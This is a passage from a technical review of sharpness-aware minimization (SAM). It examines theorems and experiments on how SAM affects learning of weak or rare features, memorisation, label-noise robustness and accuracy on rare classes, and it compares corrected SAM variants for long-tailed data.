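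SAM improved the learning of both features, but "balanced" describes these results only loosely. The easy feature improved more than the hard one, so the gap between them grew from 10.1 points to 11.9 on Waterbirds and from 5.8 to 10.2 on FMNIST-MNIST.

In CelebA and Waterbirds, the hard feature is also not the one the network needs. On CelebA, SAM most improved the representation of sex, the attribute that misleads the network about blond men. To classify a waterbird on land, the network needs to represent the bird, and SAM reduced the probing error for the bird from 11.7% to 7.8%.

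### Why a probe can succeed where the classifier fails

A low probing error means that the last layer contains the information, but the network's output weights may not use it. Suppose the last layer has one number for the bird and one for the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land. If training on the unbalanced data leaves output weights of 0.3 for the bird and 1 for the background, a waterbird on land scores 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, and the network classifies it as a landbird. A probe trained on balanced data would learn to ignore the background and classify every bird correctly, so the network has a probing error of zero even though it gets every minority image wrong.

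The probe's error is also an average over balanced groups, which can hide a high error on one of them. And a developer needs labels for both features to build the balanced data. A developer who doesn't know that the training set contains white tigers can't build it, so the final classifier may never use the better features.

Better features help when the last layer will be retrained. Springer and colleagues trained networks on pictures in several styles, then fitted a new last layer for a style the networks hadn't seen. On cartoons, for example, accuracy was 92.1% after training with SAM and 89.7% after SGD. Worst-group accuracy is a separate test that uses the network's own predictions.

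### Theorems about fast and slow features

Nguyen and colleagues also analysed SAM in the race between a fast feature, present in a share q of the examples, and a slow one, present in all of them. SAM changes the growth rules in one way. It uses the filter's dot products after the uphill move, written x̂:

x_fast ← x_fast + 3ηg × q × s_fast³ × x̂_fast²

x_slow ← x_slow + 3ηg × s_slow³ × x̂_slow²

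The uphill move lowers both dot products, so each feature grows more slowly than it would from the same point under gradient descent.

Their Theorem 3.3 shows that SAM still has a simplicity bias. If the two strengths meet the same condition as for gradient descent, and η and τ are small enough, SAM also learns the fast feature first and leaves the slow one near its random starting level, though it takes longer than gradient descent to do so.

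Nguyen and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.4 that when SAM and gradient descent start from the same weights, the gap x_fast − x_slow is smaller under SAM at every step of early training. Each x is the largest dot product of any filter with the corresponding feature. The proof assumes that the fast feature begins with a lead of at least τ, which they justify by supposing that a few training steps have already taken place.

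Theorem 3.4 alone is weak evidence that SAM learns features more evenly. Its proof also shows that neither x_fast nor x_slow is larger under SAM than under gradient descent at the same step. Gradient descent with half the learning rate would also have a smaller gap between the two at that step, because it would be only about half as far along the same path, and the gap is smaller earlier on.

### Whether SAM is merely slower

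Nguyen and colleagues' Theorem 3.5 partly answers this objection, because it compares the direction of a step instead of its size. From the same weights, SAM multiplies the ratio of slow-feature learning to fast-feature learning by

((x̂_slow/x_slow) / (x̂_fast/x_fast))²

This is greater than 1 because the uphill move removes a larger fraction of x_fast than of x_slow. A smaller learning rate would shrink both parts of the step equally, so it couldn't have this effect.

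The theorem covers only a single step, but the effect accumulates if the approximations for early training hold throughout. In that case, SAM raises x_slow further than gradient descent does by the time x_fast reaches any given level.

SAM gives the slow feature a small advantage over gradient descent in the earlier example, where the fast feature is 1.5 times as strong as the slow one and appears in 96% of images. Suppose a single filter starts with both dot products at 0.1, and τ is 0.02. In the first step, the slow feature grows 31% as much as the fast one under gradient descent and 42% as much under SAM. By the time the fast feature takes off, the slow one has grown by a factor of about 1.4 under gradient descent and 1.6 under SAM, and neither method has learned the stripes. With more filters, SAM's advantage would be smaller still, because they would share an uphill move of fixed length.

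Theorem 3.5 also expresses the tilt as a change to the data. At any one early step, SAM moves in the direction gradient descent would take if the slow feature were stronger by some factor k. In this example, k is about 1.1 for the first step, so SAM's effect on the direction is like making the stripes about 11% stronger.

Nguyen and colleagues' simulation shows a clearer difference later in training. They used 10,000 training examples, with a fast feature present in 90% of them and a slow feature one-fifth as strong. The response to the fast feature began to rise sharply at around step 250 under gradient descent and step 450 under SAM. From about step 500, SAM's response to the slow feature was higher than gradient descent's, while its response to the fast feature was still lower. SAM therefore did more than delay learning, since a delay alone would have left its response to both features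 lower.

The theorems don't cover that later stage. They also assume that the noise stays negligible, so they can't show whether the network learns the slow feature in a form that works on new images or memorises the examples that lack the fast feature.

### Weak features first

Moon and colleagues illustrate SAM's early preference for weak features with a single training point, μ = (1, 2), whose second coordinate is the strong feature. Their diagonal network gives each coordinate a weight β_j, the product of that coordinate's weights in the two layers. With τ = 1 and all the layer weights starting at the same value α, there are three possible outcomes:

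- If α is below about 0.5, both coordinates shrink to zero and SAM never fits the example.
- If α is between about 0.5 and 0.95, the weak coordinate grows faster at first and the strong one later.
- If α is above 0.95, the strong coordinate grows faster from the start.

Solving their equations for α = 0.6 shows how large the effect can be. When the network is 99.99% confident in the label, the predictor weights are:

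| Method | Weak coordinate (β₁) | Strong coordinate (β₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| SAM | 5.5 | 1.9 |

If SAM's loss goes to zero and its direction converges, it ends up in the same direction as gradient descent, (0, 1), which uses only the strong feature. Starting from 0.6, however, β₂ doesn't overtake β₁ until the margin is about 75 and the loss about 10⁻³³. No real training run goes that far, so we can infer little from the shared final direction about the network a developer would use.

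The size of τ matters just as much. Shrinking the weights and τ by the same factor leaves the equations unchanged but shrinks the margin by the square of that factor. With τ = 0.05, Foret and colleagues' default, and starting weights of 0.03, the strong coordinate overtakes the weak one at a margin of only 0.19, long before the network has fitted the example. SAM's preference for the weak feature would then end early in training. Weights in a deep network have a different scale, so this calculation doesn't show how long the preference lasts there.

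The effect depends on depth. With a single layer and a single example, SAM follows exactly the same path as gradient descent. The effect also depends on the shape of the uphill move. Moon and colleagues analyse a variant of SAM whose uphill move changes every weight by the same amount, τ. In a two-layer network, this variant shrinks to zero any coordinate whose layer weights start below τ. If the strong coordinate starts below τ and the weak one above it, the network relies on the weak feature permanently.

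For a test on real data, Moon and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. They used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. The highlights lay mainly on the strokes of the digits in networks trained with gradient descent, and more on fainter pixels and the background in those trained with SAM.

This result matches the theory qualitatively, but it doesn't measure accuracy on atypical digits. Weak features also aren't necessarily useful. On Waterbirds, for example, a network that relies more on the background would do worse on the minority.

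### The case for a stronger simplicity bias

Chang and Khanna start from the other end of training, with a network that already fits its data. They calculate whether small disturbances die out or grow, because a training method can only settle at a minimum where they die out. With gradient descent on the whole training set, disturbances die out if every curvature λ is below 2/η. Under SAM, a curvature of λ acts like

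λ + (τ/ν)λ²

where ν is the length of the gradient, which they treat as fixed. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent tolerates curvatures up to 20. If τ/ν is 0.1, SAM tolerates them only up to 10.

With random batches, it also matters whether the training examples agree. Let H_i be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on example i. Chang and Khanna build a table S with one entry for each pair of examples:

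S_ij = √(trace of H_i H_j)

The entry of S for examples i and j is zero when they curve the loss in unrelated directions, and large when they curve it in the same direction. Coherence is the largest eigenvalue of S divided by the largest curvature of any single example. Other things being equal, a minimum with higher coherence is more stable under both SGD and SAM.

For a two-layer ReLU network, Chang and Khanna prove that S is diagonal exactly when the network memorises, meaning that each training example activates a neuron of its own. They also compare networks that classify strings of plus and minus ones, where only the first two entries determine the label. Each network checks the first C entries and has one neuron for every possible pattern of them. All the networks classify every string correctly and have the same total curvature, but their coherence is proportional to n/2^C, because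 about that many of the n examples share each neuron. With 100 examples, that is 25 for C = 2 and about 3 for C = 5. SGD therefore favours the networks that check fewer irrelevant entries, and Chang and Khanna's analysis predicts that SAM favours them more strongly.

In their experiment on this task, the number of principal components needed to explain 90% of the variation in the network's features fell from 6.17 with SGD to 5.6 with SAM at τ = 0.1. The change is small, and at τ = 0.01 the number was slightly higher than with SGD. Coherence roughly halved, from 134 to 66, which fits poorly with the claim that SAM leads to more coherent solutions. Chang and Khanna explain that SAM also lowers the curvature, so the solution can be stable with less coherence.

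*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar reduction in much larger networks. Ordinary training already tends to produce features that vary in relatively few directions. SAM strengthened this tendency in convolutional networks, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, on datasets from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, and in a model trained to match images with text. But when the researchers reduced the number of directions by other means, the networks did not generalise better on natural data. The low rank therefore looks more like a side effect of SAM than the reason it improves generalisation.

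### Where the accounts disagree

Much of the conflict comes from two meanings of "simple". Nguyen and colleagues call a feature simple if gradient descent learns it quickly, whereas Chang and Khanna call a solution simple if it uses a few features shared by many examples instead of memorising each one. A feature can be both slow to learn and widely shared, as a tiger's stripes are. SAM could therefore learn more about stripes, as Springer and colleagues suggest, while relying more on shared features, as Chang and Khanna suggest. Chang and Khanna's account also agrees with the suppression of noise in the patch model, since an image's noise is the feature it shares least with other images.

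Low rank is also compatible with better learning of a hard feature. Suppose that with SGD the coat accounts for 80% of the variation in a network's features, stripes for 3%, and 17 noise directions for 1% each. The rank, measured as the number of directions needed to explain 90% of the variation, is then nine. If SAM changes the shares to 70% for the coat, 20% for stripes and 10% for noise, the rank falls to two even though the features are more balanced.

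The results also concern different stages of training. Nguyen and colleagues' theorems and the preference for weak features that Moon and colleagues report apply before the network has fitted its data, while Chang and Khanna's analysis holds only close to a minimum. These results could all be true of the same training run. Springer and colleagues found more even pulls at checkpoints throughout training, so their effect isn't confined to the early steps.

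A white coat is a harder case than stripes, because only the rare images contain it. Chang and Khanna argue that SAM disfavours solutions that rely on a small subset of examples in a unique way, which would include solutions with a neuron dedicated to white coats. But their coherence measure can't distinguish such a neuron from memorisation. Suppose 96 yellow tigers share one neuron, and the four white tigers either share a second neuron or have one each. If all the neurons have equal curvature and no yellow tiger shares a neuron with a white one, the coherence is 96 in both cases, because the yellow tigers alone determine the largest eigenvalue. The overall curvature is also the same. The theory therefore gives no reason for SAM to prefer either solution, although only the one with a shared white-tiger neuron would recognise a new white tiger.

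A count of the main directions of variation can also miss rare features. A feature that equals 1 in 4% of images and 0 in the rest has a variance of about 0.04, compared with 0.25 for one that is present in half of them. A network could therefore gain or lose a direction for white coats with little effect on the measured rank.

Moon and colleagues' analysis gives more reason to expect SAM to help with the white coat. Early in training, when all the examples have about the same weight in the gradient, the gradient of their network depends only on the average example. A coat that appears in 4% of the images then acts like a feature with 4% of its strength, so SAM's early bias towards weak features would apply to it. But the bias would also apply to accidental details of the background, which are weak on average too, so in this model SAM has no way to favour the white coat over noise.

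## Measurements on atypical images within a class

The theoretical models specify the rare subclass in advance, but image datasets rarely have labels showing which tigers are white. Counting white tigers directly wouldn't help much in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 500 training images and 100 test images in each of its 100 classes. If 4% of its tigers were white, the test set would contain about four. Kim and colleagues instead inferred how atypical an image is from how much the model's prediction for it depends on individual training images. They found that SAM's advantage over SGD is mostly on test images whose predictions depend on a handful of training images.

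### Memorisation and influence scores

Two scores compare networks trained with and without a particular training image i. The memorisation score is

mem(i) = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

where the probabilities are over random choices such as the starting weights. A score near 0 means the network would have labelled the image correctly anyway, from what it learned elsewhere. A score near 1 means it gets the image right only if it has trained on it.

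The influence score measures the effect of the same change on a test image j:

infl(i, j) = P(correct on j, trained with i) − P(correct on j, trained without i)

Suppose networks recognise a swimming tiger in the test set 90% of the time if they trained on a certain photograph of another swimming tiger, and 40% of the time if they didn't. The difference, 0.5, is the photograph's influence on the test image.

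Feldman and Zhang trained many networks on random subsets of the data (4,000 networks for CIFAR-100). For each image, they compared the networks trained on it with those that weren't, because retraining without each of the 50,000 images in turn would take too much compute. Kim and colleagues applied the same procedure to SAM and compared the results with Feldman and Zhang's published SGD scores.

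Fewer training images had memorisation scores near zero under SAM than under SGD. More had scores across the rest of the range, rather than mainly at the top, where Kim and colleagues would expect the increase if SAM were memorising pure noise. The tiger images that SAM memorised more than SGD did included close-ups of heads, tigers in water and groups of tigers. One image that scored high under both methods showed a tiger with shiny paws against a black background. Training images with moderate memorisation scores also had more influence on test images under SAM. Kim and colleagues conclude that SAM memorises rare patterns that recur in new images.

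### Why more memorisation is ambiguous

A higher memorisation score can also mean that a network has learned a subclass badly. For example, a class might contain twenty white tigers, all of which the network fits during training. If a network trained with SGD recognises a left-out white tiger half of the time, that tiger's memorisation score is 0.5. If a network trained with SAM learns the white coat better from the other nineteen and recognises the left-out tiger 80% of the time, the score falls to 0.2.

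A further problem is that moving images from the bottom of the scale to the rest of it raises the average memorisation score, whereas SAM should lower it slightly. The average score is the training accuracy minus the accuracy on left-out images, and the accuracy on left-out images should be close to the test accuracy. The main CIFAR-100 networks of Kim and colleagues fitted 99.98% of the training images with either method, and their test accuracy was 80.30% with SGD and 81.60% with SAM. The average score should therefore be about 0.20 for SGD and 0.18 for SAM.

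The downloaded scores are the most likely source of the mismatch. The SAM networks in this experiment may have done worse on left-out images than Feldman and Zhang's SGD networks, or those SGD networks may have fitted their training images less completely. Either would raise SAM's scores relative to SGD's for reasons unrelated to rare patterns. Training both sets of networks with the same settings would show how much of the difference comes from SAM.

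The influence scores are better evidence because they show that learning from one image helped a network classify another, but they depend on the same downloaded comparison.

### Sorting test images by entropy

To compare accuracy on typical and atypical images, Kim and colleagues measured how widely the influence on each test image is spread. They took the influence scores of the 500 training images in its class, scaled them into shares p_i that add up to one, and computed the entropy

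−Σ p_i log p_i

If a single training image has all the influence, the entropy is 0. If twenty images share it equally, the entropy is 3.0, and if all 500 do, it is 6.2. Low entropy therefore marks a test image as atypical. Kim and colleagues divided the 10,000 test images into five buckets, once with SGD's influence scores and once with SAM's:

| Bucket | Entropy | Images, SGD scores | Images, SAM scores | In both |
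|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most atypical) | more than 0.4 standard deviations below the mean | 1,924 | 1,913 | 1,116 |
| 2 | within 0.4 standard deviations of the mean | 2,996 | 3,181 | 1,625 |
| 3 | higher, up to 6.1 | 2,392 | 2,548 | 1,199 |
| 4 | above 6.1 | 535 | 502 | 133 |
| 5 (most typical) | no training image has any influence | 2,153 | 1,856 | 1,678 |

SAM's improvement came mostly from the atypical images, and SGD was slightly better on the typical ones. Kim and colleagues graph the accuracy for each bucket without giving the numbers, but the overall accuracies give a rough idea of the difference. SAM's overall accuracy was 1.3 points higher, which is 130 test images. If all 130 were in the most atypical bucket, SAM's accuracy there would be about 7 points higher than SGD's.

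This result is more direct than the memorisation scores because it compares accuracy on new images. But sorting the images by SGD's scores could produce part of the pattern. Suppose SAM and SGD were equally accurate overall but each made some mistakes that the other didn't. The images that every SGD network gets right would all go into the typical bucket, where SAM could only match SGD or do worse. SAM would then have to make up any shortfall in the other buckets. Sorting by SAM's scores would bias the comparison the other way. The 1,116 images that both sortings place in the most atypical bucket would give a fairer test.

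The buckets also don't correspond exactly to subclasses. An image that every network gets wrong has no influential training images, so it goes in the same bucket as the most typical images. The influence estimates are also noisy. For a test image that half of the networks classify correctly, 4,000 networks give a standard error of at least 1.6 percentage points on each of the 500 scores. If twenty training images of white tigers each raise the accuracy on a new one by a point or two, that noise can hide their contributions. The method is better at finding test images that depend on one or two close matches than at finding images from a subclass with twenty members.

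In an earlier version of the paper, Kim and colleagues trained networks with a method that favours sharper minima and penalises a complete fit. Accuracy fell most in the atypical buckets, as expected if flatness helps there. However, the method fitted only 93.2% of the training images, compared with 99.98% for SGD. If the unfitted images were mostly atypical, the same drop would follow from Feldman's long-tail argument, without any effect of sharpness.

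### The minority-alignment theorem

Kim and colleagues also analyse a linear model in which each input has three blocks of numbers. A majority example has the majority feature in the first block and random noise in the other two. A minority example has the minority feature in the second block, while its first block pushes the model towards the wrong label, as a land background does for a waterbird.

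For a new minority example, the margin is

A − B + a small random term

where A is the model's response to the minority feature and B is the strength of the opposing push, which varies between examples. The model classifies the example correctly if A exceeds B, so its accuracy on the minority is the probability that B is less than A. If B is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, raising A from 0.5 to 0.6 raises minority accuracy from 50% to 60%. With a minority fraction of 4%, overall accuracy rises by 0.4 points.

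The theorem compares two models that fit all their training examples and rely mainly on the majority feature. Their accuracy is close to 100% on the majority and 50% on examples that contain only noise, whatever the value of A. The model with the larger A therefore does at least as well overall.

The proof doesn't derive A from SAM's update, so the theorem doesn't establish that SAM aligns better with the minority feature. A separate theorem in the paper shows that sharpness-aware geometry reduces the variance of the outputs on unseen inputs in a linear model that fits its data. But lower variance isn't enough to raise minority accuracy. For example, halving the weights on the first two blocks would halve both A and B and leave the accuracy unchanged.

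The model behind the minority-alignment theorem also assumes that memorised noise hardly affects new examples, whereas in the patch model that noise makes SGD fail. The theorem therefore describes a different failure, in which the common feature outweighs the rare one.

### The privacy cost

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether an image was in the training set. The simplest method is to guess that it was when the network's highest class probability exceeds a threshold. On CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues found that this method was right 59.37% of the time for networks trained with SGD and 61.64% for those trained with SAM, where random guessing would give 50%. On a set of retinal photographs, the figures were 73.40% and 77.07%.

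Part of the reason seems to be that SGD networks more often made extremely confident predictions on unseen images, and the attack misclassified those images as training images. SAM's extra leakage could therefore occur even if it learned no more about rare subclasses than SGD did.

### Images on which SAM and SGD disagree

The selection method in *SAMOSA* relies on SAM and SGD disagreeing most on atypical images. For an unlabelled image x, the disagreement score of Kim and colleagues is

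S(x) = sum over classes of |SAM's probability − SGD's probability|

If SAM gives an image a 70% chance of being a ship and 30% of being a lorry, and SGD gives 20% and 80%, the score is 1.0.

The experiments used 11 rounds of selection, with 1,500 images each, from collections that also contained images of irrelevant classes. When 40% of the CIFAR-100 classes were relevant, the final network trained on images chosen by disagreement reached 73.24% accuracy, compared with 70.25% for the best rival selection method and 66.18% for random selection. Choosing by disagreement ranked first in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and share of relevant classes. Among CIFAR-10 ships, it picked out kayaks, flat-bottomed fishing boats and banana boats.

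In another experiment on CIFAR-10, selecting images with higher disagreement gave higher final accuracy, even though fewer of those images belonged to a relevant class. Selecting images by the disagreement among three SGD networks worked less well than *SAMOSA*, so SAM adds a benefit beyond that of using several networks.

This is only indirect evidence that SAM does better on rare subclasses, because the final network is trained with SGD. The experiment shows that labelling more kayaks helps SGD, but not that SAM can learn kayaks from the few already labelled. The score also doesn't depend on which method is right, so it would be just as high if SGD had recognised the ship and SAM had chosen the lorry. High-scoring images tended to lie near the boundaries between classes, where small differences between networks can change a prediction. Late in training, when the loss was close to zero,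 the highest-scoring images were isolated outliers with little effect on accuracy.

### Rare images and wrong labels

SAM's resistance to wrong labels seems to conflict with better learning of rare images. Foret and colleagues found that when training labels were randomly flipped, SAM outperformed all but one of the earlier methods designed for this problem. Early in training, a white tiger has a high loss because the network hasn't learned its features, and a yellow tiger labelled "bicycle" has a high loss because its label is wrong. A method that slowed the fitting of every high-loss image would slow it for both.

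Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, studied a version called 1-SAM, which makes a separate uphill move for each image instead of one for the whole batch. An image's gradient is its pull (g_i in the patch model) multiplied by the gradient of the network's output. Baek and colleagues applied the uphill move to each part separately, with 30% of the CIFAR-10 training labels wrong:

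| Method | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD | 52.48% |
| 1-SAM, uphill move in the pull only | 54.13% |
| 1-SAM, uphill move in the output gradient only | 69.17% |
| Full 1-SAM | 69.47% |

In a linear model, only the pull can change. The uphill move then multiplies an image's pull by

(1 + exp(m)) / (1 + exp(m − C))

where m is the image's margin and C is the perturbation radius times the length of the input. With C = 1, the pull of an image the network already classifies well, at m = 3, grows by a factor of 2.5. For a misclassified image at m = −3, the factor is only 1.03. Images with correct labels usually reach a positive margin first, so they keep their influence on training for longer. But the factor depends only on the margin and the input's length, so a white tiger at m = −3 is treated no better than a mislabelled image of the same length.

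Reweighting by margin accounts for little of 1-SAM's advantage in deep networks, as the table shows. The output gradient matters much more. Baek and colleagues show that, in a two-layer linear network, using the output gradient from the moved weights acts roughly like penalising the last layer's weights and the activations that feed into it. Both penalties keep the network's outputs small, so correctly classified images still have some loss and continue to affect training. This delays the fitting of wrong labels. Adding such penalties to SGD raised its best accuracy to 60.8%, closing about half the gap with 1-SAM.

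Small outputs could also reduce gradient starvation. Images of yellow tigers would still have some loss, so the network would continue to learn about stripes from them, though not about white coats.

*Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting* (2024) reports that where gradients from mislabelled images dominate the update to an individual weight, SAM reduces their influence by amplifying the gradients from correctly labelled images more. The paper's variant, SANER, strengthens this effect and further reduces memorisation of wrong labels. The same effect could hinder learning of white tigers if their gradients behave like those of mislabelled images rather than those of the correctly labelled majority.

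Agreement between examples could separate rare images from mislabelled ones. Twenty white tigers push the network towards the same feature with the same label, whereas twenty yellow tigers with random wrong labels push it in different directions, and hundreds of correctly labelled yellow tigers counteract their effect. In the patch model, SAM blocks noise by relying on a similar difference between shared and unshared patterns, which suggests that it would resist consistent labelling errors less well. If annotators labelled every white tiger "wolf", for example, the network would have a repeated pattern to learn.

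SAM is most likely to treat a rare subclass as noise when this agreement is missing. If a subclass has only one training image, no other examples reinforce its feature. If a minority example's background favours another class, the majority examples also counteract it, much as they do a mislabelled image.

Stopping training early is another risk, because it may leave rare but correctly labelled images unfitted. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) reports that with 60% of labels randomised, SAM also starts to fit the wrong labels later in training, so it needs early stopping. The accuracies that Baek and colleagues compare are likewise peaks in the middle of training, before the networks fit most of the wrong labels. In contrast, the CIFAR-100 networks that Kim and colleagues tested had fitted almost every training image.

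SAM can therefore resist wrong labels at one stage of training and do better on atypical images at another. A developer whose data contains both wrong labels and white tigers still has to choose when to stop training. If only 4% of the tigers in the validation set are white, average accuracy may peak before the network has learned to classify white tigers. An experimenter could test this by training a network with SAM on data with known rare images and known wrong labels, recording when the network fits each kind and how well it classifies new rare images.

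## Results on rare classes and labelled minority groups

Because rare classes have their own labels, researchers can test each one separately. They usually make an unbalanced dataset by deleting images from a standard one. CIFAR-10-LT keeps 5,000 training images of its most common class and only 50 of its rarest, an imbalance ratio of 100. CIFAR-100-LT at the same ratio runs from 500 images down to 5. ImageNet-LT has 1,000 classes with 5 to 1,280 images each, and iNaturalist 2018 is a naturally unbalanced dataset of 8,142 species. The tests weight all classes equally. A class is usually considered rare if it has fewer than 20 training images, or fewer than 200 on CIFAR-10-LT.

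### Saddle points in the loss of a rare class

A common remedy for class imbalance is reweighting, which gives images from rarer classes more weight in the loss. Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues (2022), in *Escaping Saddle Points for Effective Generalization on Class-Imbalanced Data*, mainly studied a deferred version. It uses the ordinary loss for the first 160 of 200 passes through the data, then weights each image by one over the size of its class. From then on, an image from the rarest class of CIFAR-10-LT counts 100 times as much as one from the most common class.

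They found that this training stops at saddle points of the rare classes' loss. At a saddle point the gradient is zero, as at a minimum, but the loss curves downwards in at least one direction, so the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, λ_min, is negative. The Hessian of the average loss hides this, because common classes make up most of the average. Rangwani and colleagues therefore computed a separate Hessian for each class:

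| | 5,000 images, SGD | 83 images, SGD | 83 images, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 23.6 | 23.1 | 14.6 |
| Smallest eigenvalue | −1.7 | −23.0 | −2.3 |
| Training loss | 0.029 | 0.0023 | 0.070 |
| Validation accuracy | 95.8% | 52.1% | 72.8% |

SAM removed most of the negative curvature and raised accuracy on the rare class by about 20 points. But SGD had already reached a training loss of 0.0023 on that class. If the curvature stayed constant, moving 0.014 along the steepest downward direction would bring that loss to zero. SAM's loss was 30 times higher, so its advantage on new images can't come from fitting the rare training images better, which is what escaping a saddle normally achieves.

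### Why a large radius might help

To explain the effect, Rangwani and colleagues analyse a simplified SAM whose uphill move is τ∇L instead of a step of fixed length. Near a saddle, this move multiplies the part of the gradient that lies along a direction of curvature λ by 1 + τλ. Their theorem concerns the average square of that part, which SAM multiplies by at least

(1 + τλ_min)²

This exceeds 1 only if λ_min is below −2/τ. The curvature must therefore be below −40 at the usual τ of 0.05, but only below −2.5 at τ = 0.8. This is the paper's theoretical argument for a large radius.

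However, squaring removes the sign, so the theorem doesn't show whether SAM moves away from the saddle. Suppose λ is −10, τ is 0.5, and the weights are a distance x from the saddle. One step of gradient descent changes x to (1 + 10η)x. For SAM, 1 + τλ is −4, so one step changes x to (1 − 40η)x. At a learning rate of 0.1, SAM crosses the saddle and lands at −3x, further away than gradient descent, which lands at 2x. At a learning rate of 0.001, SAM moves towards the saddle, to 0.96x, while gradient descent moves away from it. Rangwani and colleagues cut the learning rate at pass 160, when reweighting starts, so SAM may not have been escaping saddles in the way they propose.

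Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *SSE-SAM*, raise a different objection. The theorem assumes that gradients keep some component along the direction of negative curvature, but near a saddle the gradient goes to zero. Single batches can still have gradients where the average is zero, although these are also small once the network has fitted every image in the class. Lyu and colleagues avoid the assumption by comparing how far SAM and SGD travel along that direction. In the simplest case of their theorem, SAM travels further after two or more steps if

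λ_min ≤ −G/τ − √((G/τ)² + 3G/(ητ))

where G is the largest gradient length along the way. With η = 0.1, τ = 0.05 and G = 0.1, the curvature must be −10 or lower. The condition becomes harder to meet as the learning rate falls, which agrees with the example above.

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem for a link between saddles and poor accuracy. Rangwani and colleagues also tried escaping saddles by adding noise to the gradient, which raised rare-class accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT from 61.4% to 65.0%. A second method, which perturbs the weights with noise to find flat regions, reached 67.2%, and SAM reached 73.1%. Noise can improve accuracy for other reasons, so these results don't prove that saddles caused the poor accuracy.

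### Accuracy with a large radius

With deferred reweighting, SAM improved accuracy on rare classes in all four datasets and changed accuracy on common ones by little more than a point:

| Dataset | Common classes, SGD | Common classes, SAM | Rare classes, SGD | Rare classes, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 91.6% | 91.4% | 61.4% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 61.3% | 61.2% | 14.7% | 20.7% |
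| ImageNet-LT | 57.9% | 56.6% | 21.6% | 28.1% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 59.8% | 60.5% | 62.3% | 65.5% |

The two CIFAR results are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.9 points for the rare classes. Rare-class accuracy also rose, from 51.2% to 65.8%, when half of the CIFAR-10 classes had 5,000 images each and the other half had 50 each.

Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10-LT depended on the radius, τ. Rangwani and colleagues mostly set τ to 0.5 or 0.8 on the CIFAR datasets, at least ten times the default of 0.05. At the default, SAM reached about 63% accuracy on the rare classes, hardly better than SGD. At 0.8 it reached about 73%, but accuracy on the common classes had started to fall.

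### Which classes control the uphill move

Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *ImbSAM*, tested SAM at the default radius on CIFAR-100-LT. SAM raised accuracy on common classes from 77.8% to 79.7% but lowered accuracy on rare classes from 13.5% to 12.4%.

They blame the uphill move. Its direction comes from the gradient of the whole loss, which is the sum of a common-class part and a rare-class part:

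uphill move = τ × (∇L_common + ∇L_rare) / ‖∇L_common + ∇L_rare‖

Common classes have far more images, so their part of the gradient is usually much larger. SAM then computes the rare classes' gradient at a point chosen almost entirely to raise the common classes' loss, so it does little to flatten the loss of the rare classes.

Having more common images doesn't guarantee that they dominate the move. Lyu and colleagues calculate that with ten times as many common images, the rare images contribute comparably only if each has a gradient about ten times as long as a common one's. They consider that almost impossible. But an image on which the network is undecided has a pull of 0.5, fifty times the 0.01 of an image it labels correctly with 99% confidence. If the network fits the common classes long before the rare ones, the rare images could dominate the move for a while.

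In the patch model, the common classes also wouldn't prevent SAM from blocking a rare image's noise. Suppose a batch contains 90 common images and 10 rare ones, all contributing equally to the gradient, and the gradient is mostly noise. Each image has its own noise direction, so SAM's uphill move has a component of τ/√100, or 0.1τ, along each one, whether the image is rare or common. If only the 10 rare images determined the move, each component would be τ/√10, or 0.32τ, as if the radius were about three times as large. On this estimate, excluding the common classes from the uphill move would help the rare classes in the same way as increasing τ.

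Reweighting should have a similar effect. A weight of 9 on the rare images would give each about 0.3τ. Yet when Zhou, Qu and colleagues combined SAM with weights of 2 to 20, rare-class accuracy stayed between 12.3% and 13.5%, so the rare images' share of the uphill move can't be the only thing that affects it. They argue that larger weights also make the network overfit the few rare images more, which may have cancelled the benefit.

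### Corrections to the uphill move

ImbSAM, the method that Zhou, Qu and colleagues propose, applies SAM only to classes with at most 100 training images and uses the ordinary gradient for the rest:

minimise L_common(w) + the maximum of L_rare(w + ε) over ‖ε‖ ≤ τ

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Deep Long-Tailed Recognition*, give every class its own uphill move. Their method, CC-SAM, adds up the average losses of the classes, each at its own moved copy of the weights, so all classes count equally and the method already includes a form of reweighting. The radius for class c is

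τ_c = K × √(‖w‖ / ‖∇L_c(w)‖) / (n_c − 1)^(1/4)

where n_c is the number of training images in the class and K depends only on the number of weights. They derive this from a bound on test loss with two competing terms. A larger radius raises the first, which measures the loss at the moved weights, and lowers the second, which measures how much the training sample might mislead. The second term is larger for a small class, so the best radius is larger too. If the gradients are equally long, a class with 50 images gets a radius 3.2 times that of a class with 5,000.

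In an experiment on Places-LT, an unbalanced set of scene photographs, the direction of these moves mattered more than their length. Accuracy was 37.8% without the moves, 38.9% when they followed each class's gradient but had a fixed length, and 37.5% when they had the recommended length but a random direction. It was 40.1% when they followed the gradient and had the recommended length.

Computing a gradient for every class is slow. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Focal-SAM*, measured training times for CC-SAM between 2 and 15 times those of SAM, even when it moved only the last few layers. Their own method uses one uphill move but weights the sharpness of each class:

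minimise L(w) + c × the maximum over ‖ε‖ ≤ τ of Σ_i (1 − π_i)^s × (L_i(w + ε) − L_i(w))

Here L_i is class i's contribution to the loss, π_i is its share of the training images, and c and s are settings to tune. In CIFAR-10-LT, the most common class has about 40% of the images and the rarest has 0.4%. With s = 2, the sharpness of the most common class gets a weight of 0.36 and that of the rarest gets 0.99. With s = 0 and c = 1, the method is the same as ordinary SAM. The full method takes 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as SAM, about the same as ImbSAM.

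### Corrected and plain SAM compared

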